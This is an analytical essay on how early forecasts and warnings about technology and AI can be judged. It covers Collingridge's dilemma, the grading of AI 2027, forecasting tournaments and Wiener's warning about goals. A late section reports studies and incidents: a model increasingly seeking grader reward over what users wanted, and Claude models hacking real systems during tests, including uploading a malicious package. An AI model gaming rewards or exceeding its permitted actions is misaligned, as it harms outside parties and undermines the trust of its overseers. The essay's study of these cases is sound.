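Some safeguards depend on details of a device that are unknown until it exists, but by then the device may be hard to change. The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem, now known as Collingridge's dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To avoid a technology's harms, people must know about them and be able to change the technology. While it is new, they can change it easily but do not know what it will do. Once they know, "change has become expensive, difficult and time consuming", as Evgeny Morozov quotes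 him in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012).

*Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that a technology becomes harder to change partly because people and institutions adjust their behaviour to it, and some of them gain an interest in keeping it. Collingridge also blamed competition, long lead times and the scale of mature industries. Leaded petrol would have been fairly easy to give up during the halt in production in 1925, but by the 1970s refineries and car makers had relied on it for decades. The delay in admitting that Henderson was right did harm because the industry grew in the meantime and children went on breathing the lead.

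Suppose a firm can redesign a product for £1 million now or for £30 million in twenty years, when other industries depend on it. A warning about the product has a 10 per cent chance of being right. If the firm waits for proof, it will spend £3 million on average, three times the cost of acting now, even without counting injuries. Waiting is cheaper only if the chance is below 1 in 30. If the redesign cost £1 million at any time, waiting would always be cheaper, apart from the injuries.

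Collingridge's dilemma is only a tendency. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) identifies three assumptions behind it, about timing, knowledge and who has the power to act. Any of them can fail. For example, people knew from the start that lead was a poison, and governments limited chlorofluorocarbons even though a large industry already depended on them.

Collingridge recommended making decisions that people can easily reverse or correct, rather than trying to predict better. This approach makes a vague warning more useful, because the warning can justify keeping an alternative open even if it cannot justify a ban. A government that was unsure about lead in 1925, for example, could have kept a rival additive in production. But keeping alternatives open costs money, and it does not help with permanent damage, such as the effects of lead on a child's brain.

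### Failures of nerve and of imagination

People may also delay acting because an expert has told them the technology is impossible. Arthur C. Clarke collected such mistakes in *Profiles of the Future* (1962) and divided them into two kinds. In one, which he called a failure of nerve, the expert has the relevant facts but will not accept what follows from them. For example, the American astronomer Simon Newcomb claimed to have proved that practical flying machines were impossible shortly before the Wright brothers flew in 1903, although the basic facts of aeronautics were already in print.

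In a failure of imagination, the expert reasons correctly from the known facts but does not allow for a vital fact that is still undiscovered. Clarke's example was the French philosopher Auguste Comte, who declared in 1835 that nobody could ever learn the chemical composition of the stars. Within about thirty years, astronomers were identifying elements in stars from the spectrum of their light.

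Newcomb could have corrected his mistake at the time by reading other people's work more generously. Comte could not have described a method that nobody had thought of, as Popper's and MacIntyre's arguments would lead us to expect. But he could have avoided saying "never", since ruling out a discovery is itself a prediction about how knowledge will grow.

Clarke chose these experts because events had refuted them. People who doubted in 1967 that human hibernation would be possible by 2000 were right, and nobody accuses them of a failure of nerve. In The Technium, the writer Kevin Kelly turns Clarke's lesson into a rule that no prediction can be both believable and correct. The rule is false, since people in 1897 could easily believe that liners would get bigger, and the liners did. It would also encourage forecasters to take disbelief as a sign that they are right, though people disbelieve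 foolish predictions too.

### From "if" to "then"

Forecasters can also be too bold. Nordmann, a German philosopher and historian of science, complained that nanotechnology enthusiasts assumed engineers would manage to build whatever the laws of physics allow. He objected more broadly to "if-then" sentences in which the first half suggests a possible technology and the second half draws a consequence that demands attention now. He argued that such sentences make something merely possible seem inevitable.

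One of his examples concerns ageing. It is reasonable to say that if people could ever conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. But he thought some enthusiasts had shortened this to the claim that anyone who objects to the research is already complicit in murder, however unlikely the research is to succeed. He contrasted this with the statement that the Netherlands will be under water in a few decades if global warming continues. People who hear that ask whether the trend is real and whether they can stop it, and both questions are about present conditions.

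Nordmann also thought that ethical concern was a scarce resource. While ethicists discussed machines that read thoughts, they neglected deep-brain stimulation, in which doctors use implanted electrodes to treat tremor or depression and can alter a patient's mood. In *Mind the gap revisited* (2009), Nordmann and Rip answered the argument that it is better to raise an irrelevant concern than to be unprepared by pointing out that the same people could have been working on other questions.

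Nordmann included AI among his examples. In 2006 the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI rests on "a big assumption that could well turn out to be false". Nordmann accused him of treating two possibilities as equally likely just because neither was certain. Bostrom gave no such odds in that passage and concluded only that the possibility was important to consider. Still, Nordmann was right that nobody can infer how likely something is from uncertainty alone. AI has since advanced so far that few people would call human-level AI by 2050 incredible, but they are judging with hindsight.

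Nordmann thought people could recognise a reasonable extrapolation by seeing, for example, that it underlies research somebody is currently funding. Companies now spend enormous sums with the declared aim of building AI that matches or surpasses human abilities. By this test, discussion of such systems is no longer speculative in the sense he objected to, even if it was in 2007.

### Does speculation distract people?

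Critics now often object that talk of human extinction from AI draws attention away from harms such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read headlines about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read none.

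The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently lower concern about present harms. In one experiment, people who had read them rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which was just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. In the next, larger experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher. In all groups, people thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

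This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make readers forget present harms. But Nordmann worried about how ethicists spend their time, and it is easier to be concerned about two dangers than to work full-time on both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments do not settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

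*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms into parts that need separate evidence. Critics say, for instance, that such talk increases hype and investment. They would have to show that investment rose, that the talk caused the rise and that the rise drew attention from present harms. But ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the talk.

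Speculation can also help people notice more near-term harms. In an experiment described in *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025), people listed possible harms of AI in medicine. Among those who had no story, 79 per cent of the answers fell into three of 17 categories: damage to health, loss of services and invasion of privacy. Their answers were about as varied as if spread evenly over 5 categories. The equivalent number was nearly 8 for people who only read a story and 13 for those who also discussed one. The results don't show that the additional harms were likely, so stories may help people list dangers without helping to rank them.

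### How much speculation is worth it

Speculation may be worthwhile even if it does take time from present problems. The philosopher Huw Price argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) points out that NASA's managers aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing a space shuttle, while its engineers put the real chance at about 1 in 100. Seven people died on *Challenger*. For a technology that might kill everyone, he suggests a crude upper limit on acceptable risk of about 1 in 10 million, his figure for the risk of a serious accident on a commercial flight.

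But anyone could then demand attention by inventing a big enough disaster. Price accepts that this is a reasonable worry in general, but replies that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny and that leading scientists in the field take them seriously. His principle therefore depends on having experts whose estimates are at least somewhat reliable. Nordmann complained that people had often gone straight to the consequences without first getting such estimates.

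Other replies concern what speculation is for. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* defends it as a way of raising questions that nobody would otherwise ask. The German philosopher Armin Grunwald also accepts it, provided that people make clear what kind of knowledge it rests on and do not call it applied ethics. Nordmann himself did not object to far-fetched scenarios that help people think about what they value. An opinion piece published by the Oxford Martin School proposes that the more someone has to guess about a technology's features, the more they should keep to theory and avoid practical recommendations.

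The privacy of thoughts is a good case for that rule, because Nordmann and Rip used it in 2009 as an example of excessive speculation. They argued that the brain adapts to implants and that nobody understood the combined system well enough to predict how it would perform. Both were good reasons not to write detailed regulations for mind-reading machines that year, but weaker reasons to dismiss Moor and Weckert, who had only raised the possibility in a few carefully qualified sentences.

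## How early forecasts and warnings about AI have been graded

Moor and Weckert raised their possibility too cautiously for anyone to score it. Other writers have predicted what AI would be like in particular years, sometimes with numbers, and enough of those years have passed for people to start checking the predictions.

### A history written in advance

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, the AI risk researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published the essay "What 2026 Looks Like". It describes each year from 2022 to 2026 as if it had already happened. Kokotajlo wrote his best guess for the first year, then his best guess for the second year given the first, and so on. He did not expect every detail to come true.

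In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*, Spicer (2025) scored 35 predictions from the years 2022 to 2024 on the scale that Arb Research had used for the three science fiction writers.

| Score | For 2022 | For 2023 | For 2024 | All years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 7 | 5 | 7 | 19 |
| Ambiguous or partly right | 1 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Wrong | 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| All predictions | 9 | 10 | 16 | 35 |

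Kokotajlo was right 54 per cent of the time and wrong 20 per cent. (Spicer's post gives overall totals of 8 partly right and 6 wrong because of an adding error.) His success rate fell from 78 per cent for 2022 to 44 per cent for 2024, as expected when each year's guess builds on the last. His average score, calculated from the table, was 1.34 out of 2. Asimov's was 0.82, but he was looking 36 years ahead on average, and Kokotajlo only about three.

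Spicer spent about an hour on the scoring, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several scores after showing them to Eli Lifland, a forecaster who worked with Kokotajlo on a later scenario. Some predictions were hard to get wrong, such as that "the hype is building" in 2022. Kokotajlo also made specific predictions, including that by 2023 AI models would earn back their training costs within a year or so, and that the largest training run by 2024 would take about 5 × 10²⁵ calculations. A reader pointed to a 2024 model that had taken about 3 × 10²⁵.

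People can also disagree about whether a specific prediction came true. Spicer thought one of Kokotajlo's most impressive predictions was that the models of 2024 would not be substantially bigger than those of 2023. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, an interview for the magazine Asterisk, Collier (2026) described the same prediction to Kokotajlo as a miss, and he agreed.

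Kokotajlo's best predictions were about what the technology would do. He expected models to write "notes to self" before answering, which they now do at length, and to work in groups, checking each other's output. He called these groups bureaucracies, and developers now call them agent frameworks. He told Collier that at each stage he had asked what the obvious next step would be, and that he had been lucky with the exact years. Popper's and MacIntyre's arguments do not rule out this kind of prediction, because each step was a new use of something that already existed.

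Kokotajlo's forecasts about society and industry were less accurate. He thought new factories would ease the chip shortage in 2024, but it got worse. He also expected a wave of AI propaganda, followed by political groups in the West splitting off into separate internets by 2026. He told Collier that he had basically missed on propaganda, but later in the interview he said the effect might be as big as he had predicted without anyone realising. This is hard to rule out, because the people who run fake accounts do not publish their results. One reader of the interview insisted that he had been right, because flattering chatbots and recommendation systems shape what people think. By that standard the prediction could hardly have failed, just as a prediction of death rays could hardly fail if any harmful beam counted as one.

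### Who believed it in 2021?

There is no survey of what readers thought of the essay when it appeared. Collier says of its revenue prediction that "Not many people were saying that in 2021", and Kokotajlo thinks events followed his story more closely than most people expected, himself included. Both were speaking in hindsight, which could easily make his ideas seem more or less unusual than they were at the time.

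OpenAI's hiring of Kokotajlo is better evidence, because it happened about a year after the essay, before most of the years the essay covers had begun. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* takes this as a sign that the company had noticed his foresight. The company may have had other reasons, and the blog's author, Scott Alexander, helped to write Kokotajlo's next scenario. Still, some well-placed people seem to have taken him seriously before they could know he was right.

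The essay's success does not show how good forecasts of AI usually are. Many people published guesses about AI in 2021, and readers are more likely to go back and grade one that looks good. A fairer test would use a forecast that was famous before anyone knew how it would turn out.

### Grading AI 2027

Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, a small research group. In April 2025 he, Lifland and three others published *AI 2027*, a scenario that quickly became famous. In it, a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates programming early in 2027, then uses its AI to speed up AI research, and by the end of the year has a system far more capable than any human. In one of the two endings, AI kills nearly everyone.

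The AI 2027 scenario was not quite its authors' central forecast. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said they had wanted it to be as plausible as such a detailed scenario could be. Its timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing, but Lifland's own median for AI that could replace the best programmers was 2030.

The story *AI 2027* included many numbers so that people could check its predictions. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the pace of real events with the pace in the story. At a pace of 50 per cent, a change that takes six months in the story would take a year in reality. The paper estimates that the pace in 2025 was about 65 per cent and rates most of the predictions without numbers as on schedule.

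Individual predictions varied widely around this average. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in software, would rise from 72 to 85 per cent by the middle of 2025. It reached only 74.5 per cent, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario, but investors valued the company at $500 billion about four months later than predicted. The scenario put the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the real lead was about nought to two months.

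The result also depends on how one averages the predictions. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean pace of 75 per cent and a median of 84. The authors preferred to average by category, because they thought computing power was a weaker sign of how capable AI was becoming. On one important measure of programming ability, the pace was 66 per cent when measured against a graph the authors had published, but that graph contained an error, and the pace was 104 per cent when measured against the curve their model should have produced.

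The authors graded their own work and were fairly open about its weak points. They admitted, for instance, that a passage about how companies train models was already true when they wrote it.

### How the verdict changed

| Date | Who judged | Verdict on AI 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Readers of the forum LessWrong | Clearly too fast |
| February 2026 | The authors | 65% of the predicted pace |
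| July 2026 | The authors | About 75% |
| August 2026 | The authors | 70 to 90% |
| November 2026 | The authors | Five months ahead of the story, in how far AI speeds up AI research |

The first of these verdicts came after OpenAI released GPT-5. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, reported that GPT-5's horizon was 25 minutes at 80 per cent success. A reader replied that this was strong evidence against the scenario's model, which projected that this figure would reach four hours by the end of the year. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, was more measured, concluding that progress was faster than before but without any very large jump, since time horizons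 were doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 in 2024.

In January 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for automated programming was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. Three months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought these forward to mid-2028 and mid-2030. They moved their forecasts because time horizons were growing faster than they had expected, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed them, and businesses were spending heavily on AI that writes code.

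Some sceptics also revised their forecasts, though by less. The company FutureSearch made its own forecasts for the AI 2027 project, and its staff found the project's scenario far-fetched at the time. In FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), one staff member calls several of the scenario's predictions "scarily close to our reality" and brings forward a forecast of superhuman programming from 2032 to 2031.

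One match is good. In the scenario, a model becomes a capable hacker because it is trained in programming and web browsing. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that the hacking skills of its Claude Mythos Preview had come from general improvements in code and reasoning. The scenario gave the cause as well as the result, as Shute did with metal fatigue. Another match is much looser. In the scenario, the company sidelines employees who sympathise with AI safety, and FutureSearch compares this with the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. A reader would hardly have predicted that decision from the scenario.

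By August, the AI Futures Project thought events were moving at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's speed. But the scenario's section on mid-2026 looked wrong, because China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort. The project's largest numerical error was its forecast of how prominent AI would be in the public mind, since the survey it had chosen to measure this showed no progress.

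### The November evidence

The change in November came mainly from one report. METR's evaluators had unusual access to Anthropic, and in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) they estimated that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the baseline for that comparison as March 2024 to October 2025. METR guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration.

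Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI progress must be about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been, a rate the scenario reaches five months later. They all now think a company will probably be able to replace its human researchers with AI in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows progress. In August, even Kokotajlo gave this only a 50 per cent chance of happening before 2029.

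Their newer mathematical model did badly. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the fastest of the three, the model had put the chance of that much acceleration by November at less than 4 per cent. The authors had spent a year and a half correcting the scenario for being too fast, and on this measure the corrections made their forecast worse.

This verdict may not last either. It concerns one company and one measure, and in August the authors thought reality was well behind the story on a closely related measure, how much AI speeds up work on AI software. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times, and at the low end the world might be behind the scenario. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate properly. Related measures also vary a good deal. Anthropic's staff reported in April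 that AI made them about four times as fast at programming, while a METR study of other programmers found a gain of only 4 to 20 per cent, which METR thought was an underestimate.

Later in November, METR published its broader update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, and public models could complete tasks of up to 27 hours half the time. These tasks had answers that a computer or a person can check. The models did worse on tasks that need judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful.

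The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3, so an estimated horizon of 27 hours could really be 12 hours or 62.

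The forecaster Ajeya Cotra's experience shows how misleading an early verdict can be. In January 2026 she predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60 per cent chance that it would fall between 15 and 40 hours. In March, when Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, she concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecasts for software already looked much too conservative. METR's figure in November was 27 hours, close to her median of 24. Her January forecast now looks more accurate than she judged it to be in March, although the comparison is imperfect because METR had added harder tasks and its estimates are noisy.

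The central events of *AI 2027* are all still to come. The grades so far measure how well it described the approach to automated research, and provide very little evidence about whether its account of what happens afterwards is accurate.

### A tournament about catastrophe

A scenario has only a few authors, so it may succeed because one of them was lucky. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 people for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which rewarded accuracy and persuasive arguments. Some were superforecasters, who had been unusually accurate in earlier tournaments, and others were specialists in AI, nuclear war, climate or biology. After months of argument they still disagreed about AI. The median AI specialist put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent.

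By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* explains that both groups had expected too little from AI. The table shows the probabilities they had given to the results that occurred.

| Result | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
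| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On each question, the specialists gave the actual result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. The four results are far from independent, because a general advance in language models would raise all of them. If they amount to a single piece of evidence, the likelihood ratio favours the specialists' view of AI progress by only about 3 to 1. If they were independent, multiplying the four ratios would favour it by about 65 to 1.

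Across all 38 questions, the specialists and the superforecasters were almost equally accurate, so the superforecasters must have done better on some subjects other than AI. Both groups expected too much of green technology, for example, but the superforecasters were closer. They expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the specialists expected 0.60 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than if they had assumed that nothing would change. Perhaps the superforecasters expected less change in general, which helped them on most subjects but hurt them on AI.

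The Forecasting Research Institute found that all the correlations between people's short-term accuracy and their estimates of the risks by 2100 were close to zero. The organisers had hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose long-term estimates to trust. The lack of correlation does not show that the high estimates are as good as the low ones. Only a few of the 38 questions were about AI, so someone who understood AI well could have got an average score by misjudging other subjects, such as hydrogen prices. Even someone who predicted every test result correctly might be wrong about extinction, which depends on what capable systems do and whether people can control them. The next large group of questions, due in 2030, should give a better test of forecasters, but it will not test their forecasts of extinction.

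Experts were still underestimating some kinds of progress in 2025. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous questions in mathematics. In November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic used the company's AI to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. A 60 per cent forecast gets a respectable Brier score of 0.16 when the event happens, but the score doesn't reflect that it happened fourteen years before the deadline. The panel's forecasts had already begun to change by then. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that experts and superforecasters both raised their expectations of AI's impact within nine months.

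Forecasters sometimes guess too high as well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey in which people predicted that year's developments. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the combined forecasts were about right on test scores, too low on revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. *AI 2027* overestimated this too. Asimov and Kahn's generation made similar errors, judging machines better than they judged people's reactions to them.

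### Two old warnings about goals

Faster progress is not in itself a danger, so to judge whether people foresaw the danger, we have to look at what they warned AI would do. Norbert Wiener gave one of the earliest clear warnings in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). If people use a machine that they cannot easily stop, he wrote, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". He illustrated this with stories, including "The Monkey's Paw", in which a couple wish for money and receive it as compensation for their son's death. He made the same argument without magic by imagining a machine that learns to win a war game on points, and then recommends a policy that would win on points but ruin the country.

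The computer scientist Arthur Samuel answered Wiener in the same journal that year. Samuel had written a draughts program that learned to play better than he did, and Wiener had used it as an example. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic," Samuel wrote. He argued that anything that looked like an intention in a machine was either its programmer's or followed from the programmer's rules. His reply is a rare case of an expert judging a warning before the event. Samuel was right that nothing mysterious was going on, but he did not address Wiener's worry that the rules might have consequences the programmer had not noticed.

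In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Steve Omohundro argued that almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to protect itself, gain resources and keep its goal unchanged, because doing so helps it achieve that goal. He wrote that, without special precautions, even a robot built to play chess "will try to break into other machines and make copies of itself".

Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh assessed this argument in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014), years before anyone could test it on a capable system. They observed that it describes a perfectly rational agent, and that real AI might not be much like one. They found it more convincing as a warning that many designs could behave this way than as a prediction that all of them would.

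By 2026 there were AI systems to test. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (2026) studied OpenAI's model o3, which was trained by reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores a model's attempts and training strengthens whatever scores well. They took copies of the model from successive stages of a training run that included no safety training, and taught each copy that the grader rewarded one thing while the model's users or developers wanted another. Copies from later in the run were more likely to do what the grader rewarded.

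This is close to what Wiener described. The designers wanted useful work but could reward only a high score, and the model increasingly aimed for the score. The experiment used a single training run without the safety training a company would normally add, so it shows that the tendency can develop, but not how strong it is in products people use.

The other evidence comes from accidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examined four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems during tests of their hacking ability. The testers had told the models that everything was simulated, but had mistakenly connected them to the internet. The models saw signs that their targets were real, but gave these signs too little weight and carried on. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Anthropic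 called the behaviour reckless and misaligned, but found no attempt to hide it in any of the four cases.

The incidents support Wiener's warning more than Omohundro's, because they show a system pursuing its assigned task past the point where its makers would have wanted it to stop. AI systems did break into other machines, as Omohundro's chess robot does, but the robot does so to get more resources for chess, while Claude was taking part in a hacking test.

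### A tendency and a catastrophe

Both warnings contain a claim about how machines will behave and a claim about how much harm will result. Evidence from 2026 shows that AI systems sometimes pursue the goal that training or instructions gave them at the expense of what people meant, which confirms part of the first claim. Wiener said this 66 years earlier and gave a sound reason, so it is fair to credit him with foresight rather than luck.

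The claim about catastrophe has not been tested. Wiener's worst cases depend on a machine that people cannot stop in time, and Anthropic could stop its tests. Nobody has yet run a system that could resist a determined attempt by its makers to shut it down, so the lack of a catastrophe is only weak evidence that such a system would be safe.

The incidents are also weaker evidence for catastrophe than for the tendency. Suppose, for illustration, that we would be 90 per cent likely to see incidents like these if advanced AI were on course to escape human control, and 60 per cent likely if it were just a powerful tool that sometimes goes wrong. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, and someone who had put the chance of losing control at 10 per cent should raise it to about 14 per cent. We would be much less likely to find evidence of a system hiding its actions from its makers for its own ends if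 AI were just such a tool, so it matters that Anthropic looked for concealment.

### Two readings of one record

When a prediction of catastrophe can't yet be tested, people often judge it by the forecaster's record. Eliezer Yudkowsky has warned for more than twenty years that advanced AI will probably kill everyone. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, argued in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) that people were trusting Yudkowsky's estimates too much. Garfinkel pointed out that in 1999 Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to arrive by 2010 and to cause human extinction by default. In 2001 Yudkowsky thought his own small team could build an AI that exceeded human abilities, probably by about 2008 or 2010. Garfinkel also thought Yudkowsky had been too confident that progress would be sudden and need little computing power.

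People who replied objected that Garfinkel had picked out Yudkowsky's failures. They said Yudkowsky was about twenty when he made the clearest of these mistakes, and had since publicly rejected his early views. They also said the list left out a large success, since he had taken AI seriously when most experts dismissed it.

Garfinkel's clearest examples are warnings of extinction that proved wrong, so they bear directly on how far to trust Yudkowsky's later warnings. They count for less because he was young when he made them, but they still count. His defenders are right that a list of failures shows no more about someone's accuracy than a list of successes does. Measuring his accuracy would take a full record like Arb's, and many of his claims can't be scored because they have no date or probability. Garfinkel's criticism gives people a reason not to defer to Yudkowsky's probability of disaster,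 but it doesn't identify a flaw in his arguments.

Readers disagree about whether the 2008 debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, on the blog Overcoming Bias, counts as a success or a failure of early forecasting. Yudkowsky thought a few deep insights might let a single project improve its AI quickly enough to overtake the rest of the world. Hanson expected progress to come from many small improvements spread across many organisations, so that no project would get far ahead.

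In 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, without studying human games. After three days of training, it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky saw this as evidence for his side, because a fairly simple method had rapidly surpassed everything people had learned about the game over centuries. Hanson replied that Go was a single narrow task, so the result was little evidence of how hard it would be to build a general intelligence.

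Language models provided further evidence for both sides. They can do many kinds of work with one general method, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected. But they learned from an enormous quantity of human writing, on computers that cost billions of dollars, a process nothing like a small team working from a clever idea. Garfinkel counted the debate against Yudkowsky for reasons like this.

The evidence from 2026 is just as divided. If METR is right that AI is now responsible for most of the acceleration at Anthropic, AI has begun to improve AI, as Yudkowsky said it would. But the AI Futures Project found that the leading companies were within about two months of each other at the end of 2025, which is much closer to what Hanson expected. Neither man said in 2008 how large a lead or how fast an acceleration would prove him wrong.

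## How far a warning can be assessed before the outcome

Waiting to see who was right is a poor way to settle an argument over a warning of extinction, such as the one between Yudkowsky and Hanson, partly because the answer may come too late to be useful.

### What waiting would show

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute followed up its 2022 tournament by bringing together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. Eleven were specialists worried about AI, and eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. They spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing with each other. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that by the end the median worried participant put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the median sceptic put it at 0.12 per cent.

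Suppose an observer thinks the two groups are equally likely to be right. If no catastrophe happens by 2100, the sceptics will have given that outcome a probability of 0.9988 and the worried group 0.80. The likelihood ratio is 0.9988 divided by 0.80, or about 1.25 to 1 in the sceptics' favour. After more than seventy years, the observer would think the sceptics only 56 per cent likely to be right, up from 50 per cent. If a catastrophe does happen, the ratio is 0.20 divided by 0.0012, so an observer who survived would update by a factor of about 167 in the worried group's favour.

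A safe outcome provides so little evidence because both groups expected it. To reach odds of 20 to 1 from safe outcomes alone, the observer would have to watch about 14 independent dangers on which the groups disagreed this much, and see none of them happen. The study's definition of a catastrophe also makes the forecasts harder to score, because it covers extinction or a collapse in which the population stays below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

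The groups did not settle the question by arguing either. Their estimates started at 25 per cent and 0.10 per cent and moved only slightly closer, even though each group could summarise the other's case well. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI.

The two groups agreed about more than these figures suggest. Both thought it about 90 per cent likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work. The worried group put the chance of a range of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years at 40 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 30 per cent. They disagreed mostly about speed. The worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Many sceptics found their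 own estimates worryingly high, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". A government considering a cheap precaution may therefore not need to know which group is right.

### The Cassandra coefficient

People who can't wait for the outcome often judge the person giving the warning. Richard Clarke, a former White House official who collected cases of ignored experts, and R. P. Eddy, the head of a business intelligence firm, tried to make this more systematic. They called such experts Cassandras, after the Trojan princess in Greek myth whose true prophecies nobody believed. Their book *Warnings* (2017) sets out a "Cassandra coefficient" with four parts: the warning, the decision-makers who would have to act, the person giving the warning, and the critics. According to The Washington Times (2017), these parts cover 24 factors, and the user rates each part high, medium, low or absent.

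Clarke thinks the person giving the warning matters most. He told Big Think that a typical Cassandra is an internationally recognised expert who relies on data, has never predicted a disaster before and feels personally responsible for speaking out. He also takes a warning more seriously if critics call the expert obsessive or object to leaps of faith but never say that the data are wrong. MIT News quotes him as saying that Cassandras give their data to other experts and ask them to "prove me wrong".

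That test is useful because it directs attention to evidence, but a warning can rest on good data and still be wrong. When Paul Ehrlich predicted mass starvation in 1968, the world's population was growing fast, but he misjudged what would happen to the food supply. A critic could have accepted his population figures and still rightly rejected his conclusion.

Many of the other factors help to predict whether people will ignore a warning rather than whether it is true. Clarke says, for example, that people giggle when he asks them about an asteroid destroying a city, partly because they have seen Bruce Willis blow up an asteroid in a film. Fiction can therefore make a real danger harder to take seriously. But people also laugh at unfounded warnings, so their laughter is little help in judging whether a danger is real.

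Clarke and Eddy found their factors by studying experts who had been right. To learn which traits distinguish sound warnings, they would also have needed to study experts who had been wrong. If 80 per cent of vindicated experts and 80 per cent of mistaken ones relied on data, relying on data would have a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning it would not help tell the two groups apart.

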